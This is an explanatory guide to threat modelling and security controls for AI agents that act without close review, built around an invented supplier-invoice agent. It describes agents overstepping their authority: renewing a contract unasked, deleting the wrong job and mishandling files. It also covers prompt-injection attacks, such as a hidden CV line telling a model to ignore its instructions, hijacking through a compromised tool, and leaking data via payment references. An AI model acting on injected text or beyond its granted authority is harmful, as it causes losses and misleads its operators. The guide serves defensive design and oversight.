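# Security architecture and threat modelling for AI agents that act with little human review

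## What changes when an AI agent acts without review

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to achieve a goal. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, sort email and pay bills. An agent's security architecture is the set of design decisions that determine what it can access and what stops it when something goes wrong. Those decisions are based on a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and which controls limit it. Security teams have designed architectures and modelled threats for ordinary software for decades. Agents make this work harder because text in an email or a web page can redirect the agent that reads it, and because, when nobody reviews the agent's actions, a payment or a deletion may be final before anyone notices.

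### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs other software to open a file or move money. This software, called the harness, connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to follow one task from start to finish.

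The harness first assembles a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, some facts about the working environment and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model. Software converts the text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a fragment of text, and the model generates more tokens in reply. Sometimes the reply is a finished message for the user, but in the middle of a task it is more often a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool request. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

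A model's context is everything it receives at a given step, including instructions, documents, tool results and stored notes. The context has a maximum length, and when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) points out that a plain chatbot remembers only the current conversation, while an agent may save text to storage and read it back in a later task. Hostile text saved in an agent's memory can therefore remain there after the task that introduced it ends.

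In Bolin's account, tool output joins the same sequence of text as the developer's instructions, which matters a good deal for security. Each item in the sequence has a role label (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have, but nothing outside the model enforces that ranking. Bolin also notes that Codex confines its own command-running tool to a sandbox, an environment with limited file and network access, but does not confine tools that users add from elsewhere, which need their own restrictions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, similarly warns that an agent with a harness is not necessarily isolated.

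### What little human review looks like

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026. It urged organisations to begin by assessing how much autonomy a system needs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, the technology adviser Heaton (2026) gives an example of each of the agency's three levels of human involvement. The person is in the loop when an agent only suggests actions, on the loop when the agent needs approval for each step, and outside the loop when the agent acts alone. Many writers instead use "on the loop" for a person who watches and can step in but does not approve each action, so it is worth asking a supplier what the phrase means.

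An agent's level on paper does not determine how much review its actions get. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure proves little by itself. In a more informative experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and partway through each session replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

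Three things weaken this evidence somewhat. The testers worked in a test environment, not on systems they would have to keep using. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces the prompts. The drop over a session looks like fatigue, but it may have occurred because testers who clicked through quickly reached the fiftieth prompt more often. Still, the true rate could be well above 13.6% without making manual approval look like a dependable control. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions also start with the prompts switched off.

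The product, auto mode, replaces human review with an automated check. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, far more than the testers did, but let 116 through. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, but continued to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Data from outside coding are sparser and slightly older. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public API. About 73% appeared to have some form of human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though Claude made these classifications from limited context. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%), which is a concern if review matters most on complex tasks. Among Claude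 Code users, the share of sessions on full automatic approval rose from roughly 20% for newcomers to over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had evidently moved from approving individual actions to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

Nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, where a mistake is often easier to reverse than a bank transfer because a developer can restore an earlier version of the file.

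An agent acts with little human review when most of its consequential actions finish before any person has considered them. This can happen because the design includes no reviewer or because the reviewer approves out of habit, and the difference matters little for security.

### Why a model cannot keep instructions apart from data

Prompt injection, named in 2022, is an attack in which the model acts on an attacker's text as if it were an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no direct access to the agent and plants the text in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the NCSC's argument for why the problem is so hard to cure. The December 2025 post is by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, who had noticed that many colleagues with web security experience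 mistook prompt injection for a problem they already knew.

The attack they knew was SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. Suppose a website lets staff look up a supplier by name, and the program builds its query by pasting whatever they type into a command. Someone types a name, then a quotation mark that ends the name early, then a second command that deletes the supplier table. The database receives a single string and may run both commands, executing text that the programmer regarded as data.

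Programmers fixed this with the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the typed text separately. The database interprets the command without reference to the text, so whatever fills the gap can only be a value to compare or store. If someone types a deletion command, the database searches for a supplier with that name. The protection works just as well against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because it does not depend on recognising them.

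David C describes an attack on a language model that looks like the one on the database. A recruiter's tool instructs a model to score a CV against a job's requirements and then supplies the CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The database fix can't be applied here, because the model receives the instruction and the CV as one run of tokens and uses all of them to predict the next token. The developer intends some text to be obeyed and the rest only to be processed, but this instruction/data boundary does not exist in the model's mechanism.

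Developers have also tried to separate instructions from data by training models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, marking the data sections, and running detectors that look for injection attempts. David C accepts that such measures can make an attack harder, but objects that they all impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. He is most critical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword the attack.

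He instead compares a language model to a confused deputy, a privileged component that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges for that party's benefit. Developers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so it is sensible to plan for the confusion. If an agent can call a tool, the designer should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to that tool, because a successful injection may give the attacker the equivalent. Protection has to come mainly from ordinary software that limits what the system can do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

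He also worries about timing. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites but most of them had not yet dealt with the risk. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of application with a similarly poor understanding of the risks.

The claim about mechanism describes how current models work and is hard to dispute. The claim that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection is a forecast, and David C words it as one ("very possible", "a good chance"). Models have become harder to fool since he wrote. In a July 2026 evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode on. With the permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest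 models was 0.09%. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, at 5.83% with automatic review and 19.03% with full access.

Those are good results for Anthropic, but they don't rule out injection the way a parameterised query does. The attack texts came from a set tuned against an older Claude model, so the results are weaker evidence about an attacker who tunes against the model actually in use. And 0.09% is about one success in 1,100 attempts, which is not a large number of emails. Such a low rate makes each attempt less likely to work, but it doesn't justify giving the model a privilege whose misuse the business could not survive.

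### Three assumptions that no longer hold

Injection requires an attacker, but agents can also go wrong without one. OpenAI illustrates this by comparing three ways of handling the same invoice.

An employee checks an invoice against the purchase order and the supplier record, notices anything odd, and decides whether to pay or ask. Conventional software applies fixed validation and payment rules, and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and adapts when information is missing. For a routine, approved invoice, all three make the same payment.

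Now suppose the subscription to a document-signing service that invoice processing depends on is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and escalates the decision. The conventional program has no rule for renewals, so it stops. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription serves its task and try to pay. If the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, every component involved would permit the payment. But a renewal is a legally binding contract, and nobody gave the agent the job of entering into contracts.

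Conventional software would have been safe here because its paths are fixed. A reviewer can read the code and work out what the program will do with a given input. Hayum and colleagues call its decision boundaries exhaustively testable, which is an overstatement for most real software, but the contrast with agents holds. An agent's behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters, and the same input can produce different outputs. When something goes wrong, there is no faulty line of code to find, and even after retraining it is difficult to confirm that the fault has gone. A threat model for an agent therefore has to cover whatever the agent's tools would allow, in any order, and not only the steps its developers expect.

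An AI agent acting without review breaks the assumption that a valid credential implies a permitted action. The assumption does little harm for most programs, because the code that holds the password for a payment system does only one thing with it. An agent with the same password might do anything the payment system accepts, including things it was not authorized to do, and a control that checks only the credential will not detect them.

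An attacker can exploit the same gap. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's May 2026 guidance, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. A malicious actor compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and, through it, uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. This is another example of the confused deputy problem. The logs record each action under a trusted identity, so the actions look legitimate and the attack takes longer to discover.

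Human reading is a safeguard for chatbots, because an answer has little effect on the world until someone reads it. Hayum and colleagues observe that people read chatbot answers because that is how they get any value from them. This oversight therefore requires no extra effort. An agent's output is the action itself, so a mistaken or manipulated output takes effect at once unless some other control intervenes. A chatbot's user also chooses what text to give the model, whereas an agent collects its own text from searches, files and messages as it works, and some of it was written by strangers.

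### How new the problem is

Cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly produced the May 2026 guidance. They want organisations to handle agent security within established cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are IT systems that run on hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the usual threats, so proven practices such as access management, monitoring and incident response should carry over. Yet they also conclude that agents bring security risks beyond those of traditional software or generative AI, and concede that governance mechanisms for human actors do not always transfer to autonomous agents.

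In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked industry and researchers how to secure agents. Its *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* acknowledged that some of the risks, such as flaws in authentication, overlap with those of other software. NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents present novel threats and that fundamental security principles remain relevant but need adapting.

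*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a Technology Policy Institute review of more than 80 substantive replies, found much the same. The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than build a parallel one, though respondents still treated agents as categorically different from both software and chatbots.

Respondents can want one rulebook and still think it has gaps, and the replies identify some of these quite precisely. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the federal definitions of a security incident do not fit the case of an authorised agent that causes harm. In the subscription example nobody broke in, so a team that waits for evidence of a break-in would have nothing to investigate. Several other filers argued for at least one deterministic control, a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model and that gives the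 same result whatever the model outputs. Ordinary systems already have many such rules, but the designer of an agent can no longer count on the model itself to behave deterministically.

Some of the filers that agree have a commercial interest, because they sell identity systems, monitoring and sandboxes. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several are promoting their own approach to agent identity as the foundation for everyone else's. This is a reason for caution about particular products, but it weakens the general diagnosis less, because the Five Eyes agencies reach a similar one and have no products to sell.

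The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears. Least privilege, the principle of giving each component only the access it needs, and logging both matter more for an agent than for a fixed program. But designers can no longer carry over a control without asking what it relied on. David C's complaint about SQL is an example, because the category was familiar but its usual fix does not work. Hayum and colleagues add that agent risks compound the older ones rather than replace them, so an agent with perfect defences against injection can still be compromised through a stolen password.

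### The running example

The example throughout is an invented company whose agent pays supplier invoices. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying suppliers is not obviously one of those, so it is a fair test of the methods.

| Feature | Invented figure or fact |
|---|---|
| Source of work | A shared mailbox that receives supplier invoices |
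| Volume | 24,000 invoices a year, about 100 each working day |
| Average invoice | £150 |
| Records the agent reads | Supplier records and purchase orders |
| Consequential tool | A payment service |
| Balance of the account behind it | £400,000 |

For each invoice, the harness places the email in the model's context, the model requests the matching supplier record and purchase order, and if they agree, it requests a payment. Payments normally total about £15,000 a working day, or £3.6 million a year. A clerk who spent three minutes on each invoice would need five hours a day to check them all, so the company would like the agent to work alone.

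In the worst case, the agent can send the whole £400,000, roughly 27 working days of ordinary payments, unless the company sets some other limit. Anyone who knows the mailbox address can send text to the model.

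## Setting what the agent may do without approval

The invoice company has to decide what it wants the agent to do, and how much of that work the agent can finish alone, before it chooses any security control. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC gave organisations similar advice in August 2026, telling them to settle how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept before picking safeguards. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

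In Turner's account of the three levels of human involvement, a person in the loop approves actions before they happen, while a person on the loop only monitors the agent and can intervene. This account matches common usage but differs from Heaton's.

### Writing the scope

The NCSC wants organisations to document which activities fall inside and outside an agent's scope, including any "red lines" the agent must not cross. For the invoice agent, this document could fit on one page, and a named person in the business would sign it.

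| Part of the scope | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay supplier invoices for things the company has already ordered |
| Permitted activities | Match each invoice to a supplier record and a purchase order, and request payment if all three agree |
| Excluded activities | Entering or renewing contracts, adding suppliers, changing bank details, paying an account that is not on the supplier's record, changing its own limits |
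| Data it can read | The invoice mailbox, supplier records, purchase orders |
| Actions it can take | Request a payment, refer an invoice to a clerk |
| When it must stop | Any mismatch or missing record |

The words "already ordered" exclude the subscription renewal in OpenAI's example because it is a new commitment, so the agent has to refer it to someone.

Loose wording can cause mistakes even when nobody is attacking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An invoice agent could similarly confuse two suppliers with similar names, so its scope should require matching by supplier number.

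The model also needs to be told its scope, but instructions alone enforce it weakly. Turner reports that the NCSC warns against relying on prompting alone. The agency also points out that constraints can disappear when software compresses a long context, so critical instructions may need repeating. It helps to identify, for each line of the scope, which software would stop the agent from breaking it. Where there is none, the company is relying on the model to comply.

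### Sorting the actions

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. An agent that an attacker has misled about an invoice could easily be wrong about whether the invoice needs checking.

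*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working platform on which coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. Without approval, the agent can read logs and documentation and, by default, edit files in the user's project directories. It must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because that could change its own permissions. It must always ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands.

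The invoice agent's actions sort in a similar way.

| Action | Impact | Likelihood of error | Reversibility | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice and look up records | Low, if the data stays inside | Low | Nothing to reverse, unless data leaks | Automatic |
| Refer an invoice to a clerk | A short delay | Moderate | Easy | Automatic |
| Pay a matched invoice of modest size | Limited by the amount | Low, but an attacker can raise it | Difficult | Automatic within a limit |
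| Pay a large invoice | Serious | Low, but an attacker can raise it | Difficult | Needs approval |

The likelihood column is the least reliable. A company can work out what a wrong payment would cost and ask its bank how often the bank recovers such payments, but it can't know how many people will send hostile invoices next month. A success rate from someone else's tests doesn't measure that. Where an error would be both serious and hard to reverse, it is safer to classify the action as if the error will happen.

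### Measuring what the agent can reach

Sorting gives the company a category called "automatic within a limit", but it doesn't set the limit. OpenAI offers three measures that help.

The reachable surface covers which systems and data are open to the agent, what it can do with them, and where it can send information or money. For the invoice agent, this includes the mailbox, the supplier records, the purchase orders and the payment service. Until a control restricts the payee, it also includes every bank account the payment service can send money to.

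The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply goes out limits what the agent can send, but it has still read sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route. The invoice agent has no tool for sending email, which removes one such route. But a bank payment often carries a short reference that the recipient can read, so a hijacked agent could leak a few characters of supplier data with each payment.

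The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can cause before it needs a separate decision from someone else. With no limit in place, this is a single payment of £400,000.

The company allows payments up to £5,000 without approval and requires a person to approve anything larger. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so the threshold should be enforced in the payment service, where nothing the model writes can change it.

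The largest single payment the agent can complete alone therefore falls from £400,000 to £5,000. The agent can still pay out the full £400,000 alone, because 80 payments of £5,000 would empty the account and it makes more than 80 payments on an ordinary day. The company also needs to limit the total paid over a period, and that limit belongs with the other restrictions on the payment tool. The threshold would not stop payment of a false invoice for £4,900 either. Still, letting payments up to £5,000 through without approval is a clear rule to start with.

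### Two scales of autonomy

Several companies have published scales for grading agents. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* grades a system by how hard it is to predict the path data will take through it.

At level 0, each request produces one model call. At level 1, the system makes several calls in a fixed order. At level 2, a model chooses between branches at fixed points, and a designer can still list every possible path. At level 3, the model freely decides which tools to call and when to finish. Because the model can loop, the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps, so listing them all is impractical.

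NVIDIA attributes most of the risk to an agent's tools rather than its level, so a level 3 agent with no sensitive tools may be fairly safe. A higher level mainly makes it harder to tell whether untrusted text can reach a sensitive tool.

The invoice agent, running in a harness like the one Bolin describes, is at level 3. Yet it does almost the same job every time: it reads the invoice, looks up two records, compares them and pays. A level 1 or level 2 system might be able to do most of this, and the company should check before accepting the unpredictability of level 3. For repetitive tasks, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners similarly suggest considering alternatives that may carry less risk than an agent.

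For level 3, NVIDIA recommends cleaning untrusted data when the system retrieves it, and taint tracing. Taint tracing marks a run once untrusted data enters it, then blocks sensitive tools or asks a person to authorise them again. NVIDIA treats manual approval of every sensitive tool as a last resort. This scheme suits the invoice agent badly because every run begins with an email that a stranger may have written. Taint tracing would mark every payment, and the clerk would be back to checking 100 a day.

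*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published by Amazon Web Services (AWS) in November 2025, distinguishes agency, the range of things a system can do, from autonomy, how far it can act without a person. AWS illustrates its four scopes with the example of scheduling a meeting. In scope 1, the agent finds a free time and the user makes the booking. In scope 2, the agent makes the booking after the user approves it. In scope 3, the user asks for a meeting and the agent books it without checking back. In scope 4, the agent books a meeting without being asked, after seeing in a summary of an earlier call that six people agreed to meet.

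AWS's matrix also considers who starts the work, which NVIDIA's levels leave out. An incoming email starts the invoice agent, which is typical of scope 4. But AWS also describes scope 4 systems as having comprehensive access to other systems, and the invoice agent has only one consequential tool. AWS says an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse, but both increase together across its four scopes. An agent with a narrow job and nobody watching it therefore has no obvious place in the matrix. The company should probably apply scope 4's monitoring and keep the agent's access as narrow as it is.

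Neither scale includes an amount of money. A company can use them to decide how closely to examine a design, but it has to base the £5,000 figure on how much it can afford to lose and how many payments its staff can check properly.

### What human approval achieves

Everything above £5,000 now depends on a person's attention. People can face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code prompts. The later figure was 97%.

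A high approval rate could mean that the agent rarely asks for anything bad. Anthropic's August post gives a more useful comparison, in which users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the gap doesn't measure vigilance alone. But it suggests that the same users will refuse things when they can understand the choice.

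Many users also turn off some approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, text commands that can do almost anything on a computer. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing at least some shell commands without a prompt.

Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still approve some actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%, which was not significantly lower than for the rest. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, were more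 likely to report approving actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%), and the difference held after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

These results are self-reported, the sample was not meant to represent all developers, and the researchers don't claim that knowing about incidents causes carelessness. But the results give little support to the idea that training or warnings alone will make developers review approvals carefully. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve more without close review, so the agents that do the most may get the least scrutiny.

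*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the invoice company's situation, because the 113 participants were not software professionals and the agent's actions included spending money and sending information. Each participant supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually, another had a model review the actions, and the third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence.

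Yan found that standing rules gave the weakest protection of the three designs, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual approval. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they often agreed when the agent asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under standing rules. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Still, the result is a good reason for a company to use "never" for actions it already knows it would refuse. No invoice requires the agent to change a supplier's bank details, so the scope excludes that outright.

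Some approvers are attentive but lack the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Of those, 80 involved actions that ran on automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts. A prompt may show a routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py", but approving it runs whatever code is in the file, which even a careful approver can't see from the prompt.

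A payment request has the same problem if the clerk sees only the name of the payment service and a button. The clerk also needs to know that this payment sends £7,200 to an account the supplier added two days ago. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. AWS adds that an agent escalating a case should explain what it attempted, why it is uncertain and which options it recommends.

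Whoever has misled an agent may also influence its explanation of what it is doing. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its automated reviewer sees, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. To give a clerk reviewing a payment similar protection, ordinary software should fill in the amount, payee and account from the payment request itself, and display the agent's reasons separately.

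The £5,000 threshold also limits how many requests the clerk receives. Since the average invoice is £150, no more than 3% of invoices can exceed £5,000, or those invoices alone would push the average above £150. The clerk therefore receives at most 720 requests a year, or about three each working day. A £500 threshold would cut the largest payment the agent can make without approval to a tenth, but by the same arithmetic it could send the clerk up to 30 requests a day.

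Sending the clerk fewer requests may not be enough. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so the clerk also needs a readable request and enough time to check it. The company should not raise the threshold just because the clerk has approved a long run of requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

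### Whether to limit agents to low-risk tasks

If the company followed the Five Eyes agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, it might not deploy this agent at all. The agencies give this advice mainly because they regard methods for evaluating agent security as immature and standards as still developing. Failures often emerge from interactions between components, so they are hard to foresee by checking each component separately. Until evaluation methods and standards improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the British agency considers an agent unready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

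AWS and OpenAI argue for giving agents wider autonomy inside enforced limits. AWS contends that a model cannot reliably enforce boundaries on itself, and that restraining it through prompts works against the adaptability that makes agents useful. It recommends placing deterministic controls outside the agent to govern every tool, operation and piece of data, then letting the agent work freely within them. OpenAI adds that staff may turn to ungoverned tools when controls make legitimate work difficult, so a company can start with a narrow purpose and expand the agent's capabilities as it gathers evidence that the limits work.

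AWS goes too far when it says that manipulating the model cannot bypass such controls. Turner reports the NCSC's warning that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in the controls themselves. Even a perfect control allows any action within its limits, including paying the false invoice for £4,900. Both companies also sell services for running agents. The agencies don't have to spend five hours a day checking invoices.

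The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The Five Eyes guidance includes advice on approval for high-impact actions and on increasing autonomy in stages, which would be unnecessary if every agent were limited to trivial work. The NCSC's August advice goes further and covers higher-risk uses, for which it recommends both human oversight and technically enforced controls. The two sides still disagree about whether enforced limits can turn a risky task into a low-risk one. Paying suppliers is a sensitive task, but an agent that could lose no more than a few thousand pounds before someone noticed might be an acceptable risk for this company. The £5,000 rule doesn't yet limit losses to that level, because the agent can still reach the whole balance. Until there is a working limit on the total, the agencies' advice is the better guide, and the agent should prepare payments for a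 person to release.

### Where the law requires human involvement

The law limits how far an organisation can automate some decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

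The Article 22 right belongs to individuals, so it doesn't cover decisions about paying a limited company. A sole trader is an individual, however, and an automated refusal to pay might affect one seriously enough for the right to apply. The invoice agent refers every mismatch to a clerk, so a person decides whether to refuse payment. The clerk has to exercise real judgement, because European data protection authorities do not accept that token human involvement avoids Article 22. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with rules that are looser for most decisions.

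Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment and in assessing people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action. Paying supplier invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 probably does not apply to this agent.

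The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Anyone deploying an agent for one of the listed uses should check the date in the current legal text before removing human review.

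## Naming the security architect and the person who owns the risk

Someone has to sign the invoice agent's scope, and someone has to build the £5,000 threshold into the payment service and check that it stays there. In a small project, one developer may end up doing all of it. *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026), a design pattern for companies deploying agents, explains that a developer who writes an agent's prompt is also setting security rules, choosing which data the agent can reach and deciding what it may do unasked. Aurelius and Vitruvius argue that if nobody else makes those decisions, the developer will default to full autonomy because it is easiest to build. They give no data for this, but it is easy to believe because an approval step takes extra work to build.

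It helps to separate four roles. The builder writes the agent, its prompts and its tools. The security architect is responsible for the system's security design and for keeping its threat model current. The operator runs the agent day to day and can stop it. The risk owner is the named person in the business who has authority to accept or refuse the residual risk (the risk that remains after the controls) and who answers for the outcome. At the invoice company this is the finance director, because the agent spends from the finance department's account.

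### What the architect does

The architect starts by drawing the system. For the invoice agent, the drawing shows the mailbox, the harness, the model, the company's records and the payment service. It also marks each trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust. The connection from the mailbox to the model needs the most attention because it carries text written by strangers. The architect then leads the threat modelling with help from the builder, who knows how the software actually works, and a clerk, who knows how suppliers behave.

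Next the architect decides where the controls go. In Aurelius and Vitruvius, the architect chooses how to isolate an agent, which network addresses and tools it can use, and what level of spending or errors should make the software pause it. The builder implements these choices. A builder in a hurry might put the £5,000 threshold in the prompt, where it would appear to work as well in a demonstration as it would in the payment service.

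Before release, the architect checks that the controls in the threat model exist and work, and can block the release if they don't. After release, the architect reviews changes, including small ones. Aurelius and Vitruvius point out that a new prompt may alter which tools an agent picks in ways that are not obvious from reading the prompt. For convenience, the clerks might also want the invoice agent to email suppliers when a purchase order number is missing, but this would give a hijacked agent a way to send supplier records to anyone.

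### What the architect has to know

Much of the work is ordinary security architecture, and many candidates will come from web or application security. The NCSC's David C singles out people with that background because they have fixed injection before and may expect the same kind of fix to work again. An experienced web developer may add a filter and mark the problem as resolved, when a newcomer might still ask how to stop a hostile invoice. David C wants security teams and risk owners to understand that no product or appliance can fully remove the risk of prompt injection, and he advises caution about any vendor that claims to "stop" it.

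A good interview question is how the candidate would protect the invoice agent from a malicious email. An answer that covers scanning the email but not the payment service is a bad sign.

David C also repeats a rule of thumb from a discussion on X: while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. The invoice agent breaks this rule because it reads email from strangers and can make payments. The architect has to notice this, tell the finance director, and propose a way to compensate for it.

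Aurelius and Vitruvius call for statistical testing over many runs, because a single pass proves little. The architect also has to consider permissions in combination. Sotiropoulos, a senior security architect at the firm Kainos, wrote the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* for the UK government. He suggests listing every proposed integration with its permissions and asking a security specialist what harm the system could do with them. He would also examine what happens if the system uses the integrations in the wrong order.

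### Who decides what

| Matter | Proposes | Decides | Receives notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Builder, with the architect's advice | Risk owner | Operator |
| Threat model | Builder and operator, who supply the facts | Architect | Risk owner |
| Release | Builder | Risk owner, once the architect has cleared it | Operator |
| Incident | Architect, once the operator has stopped the agent | Risk owner, on reporting and restarting | Builder |

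The operator should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. A hijacked agent could empty the account through payments that need no approval while the operator was still trying to reach the finance director.

Authority over release is the hardest to assign, because an architect whose block nobody can overrule has in effect become the risk owner, while a block that the finance director can overrule informally achieves very little. One workable arrangement lets the architect block only on stated grounds, such as a missing control or an outdated threat model, and lets the risk owner overrule a block only in writing and for a limited time. Aurelius and Vitruvius divide the work similarly, with the architect defining the gates that a release must pass and the business owner signing off on deployment.

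Larger companies may need more detail than four rows. *Questions about Secure by Design*, from the UK's Government Digital Service, includes an indicative matrix for assigning security responsibilities across delivery teams.

### Why the builder and the security team should not accept the risk

The builder should not accept the risk, because they have a deadline, would be judging their own work, and will not bear the loss. Most finance departments apply the same principle when they don't let the person who raises a payment approve it. The UK's Ministry of Defence (MOD) separates the roles in its own projects. Under its *Secure by Design Requirements* (2023), a senior responsible owner must make sure the delivery team has a published risk appetite, a statement of how much cyber risk the team may take.

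The security team shouldn't decide whether to accept the risk, because it understands the threats but doesn't know what the agent is worth to the business. At the invoice company, the decision means weighing a possible loss of £400,000 against about 1,200 hours of clerks' time a year, and the finance director is responsible for both. A security team that would be blamed for a theft but get no credit for the saved hours has good reason to refuse. If management pressures the team into signing, the business has less reason to pay for better controls, because the risk now appears to belong to someone else.

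The UK government's *Secure by Design Principles*, which are mandatory for its departments, require risk owners to be senior people with the experience, knowledge and authority to lead on security. Security professionals support the delivery team. The accompanying *Secure by Design Policy* separates the executive who answers for adopting the approach from the senior leader who answers for the cyber risks of services.

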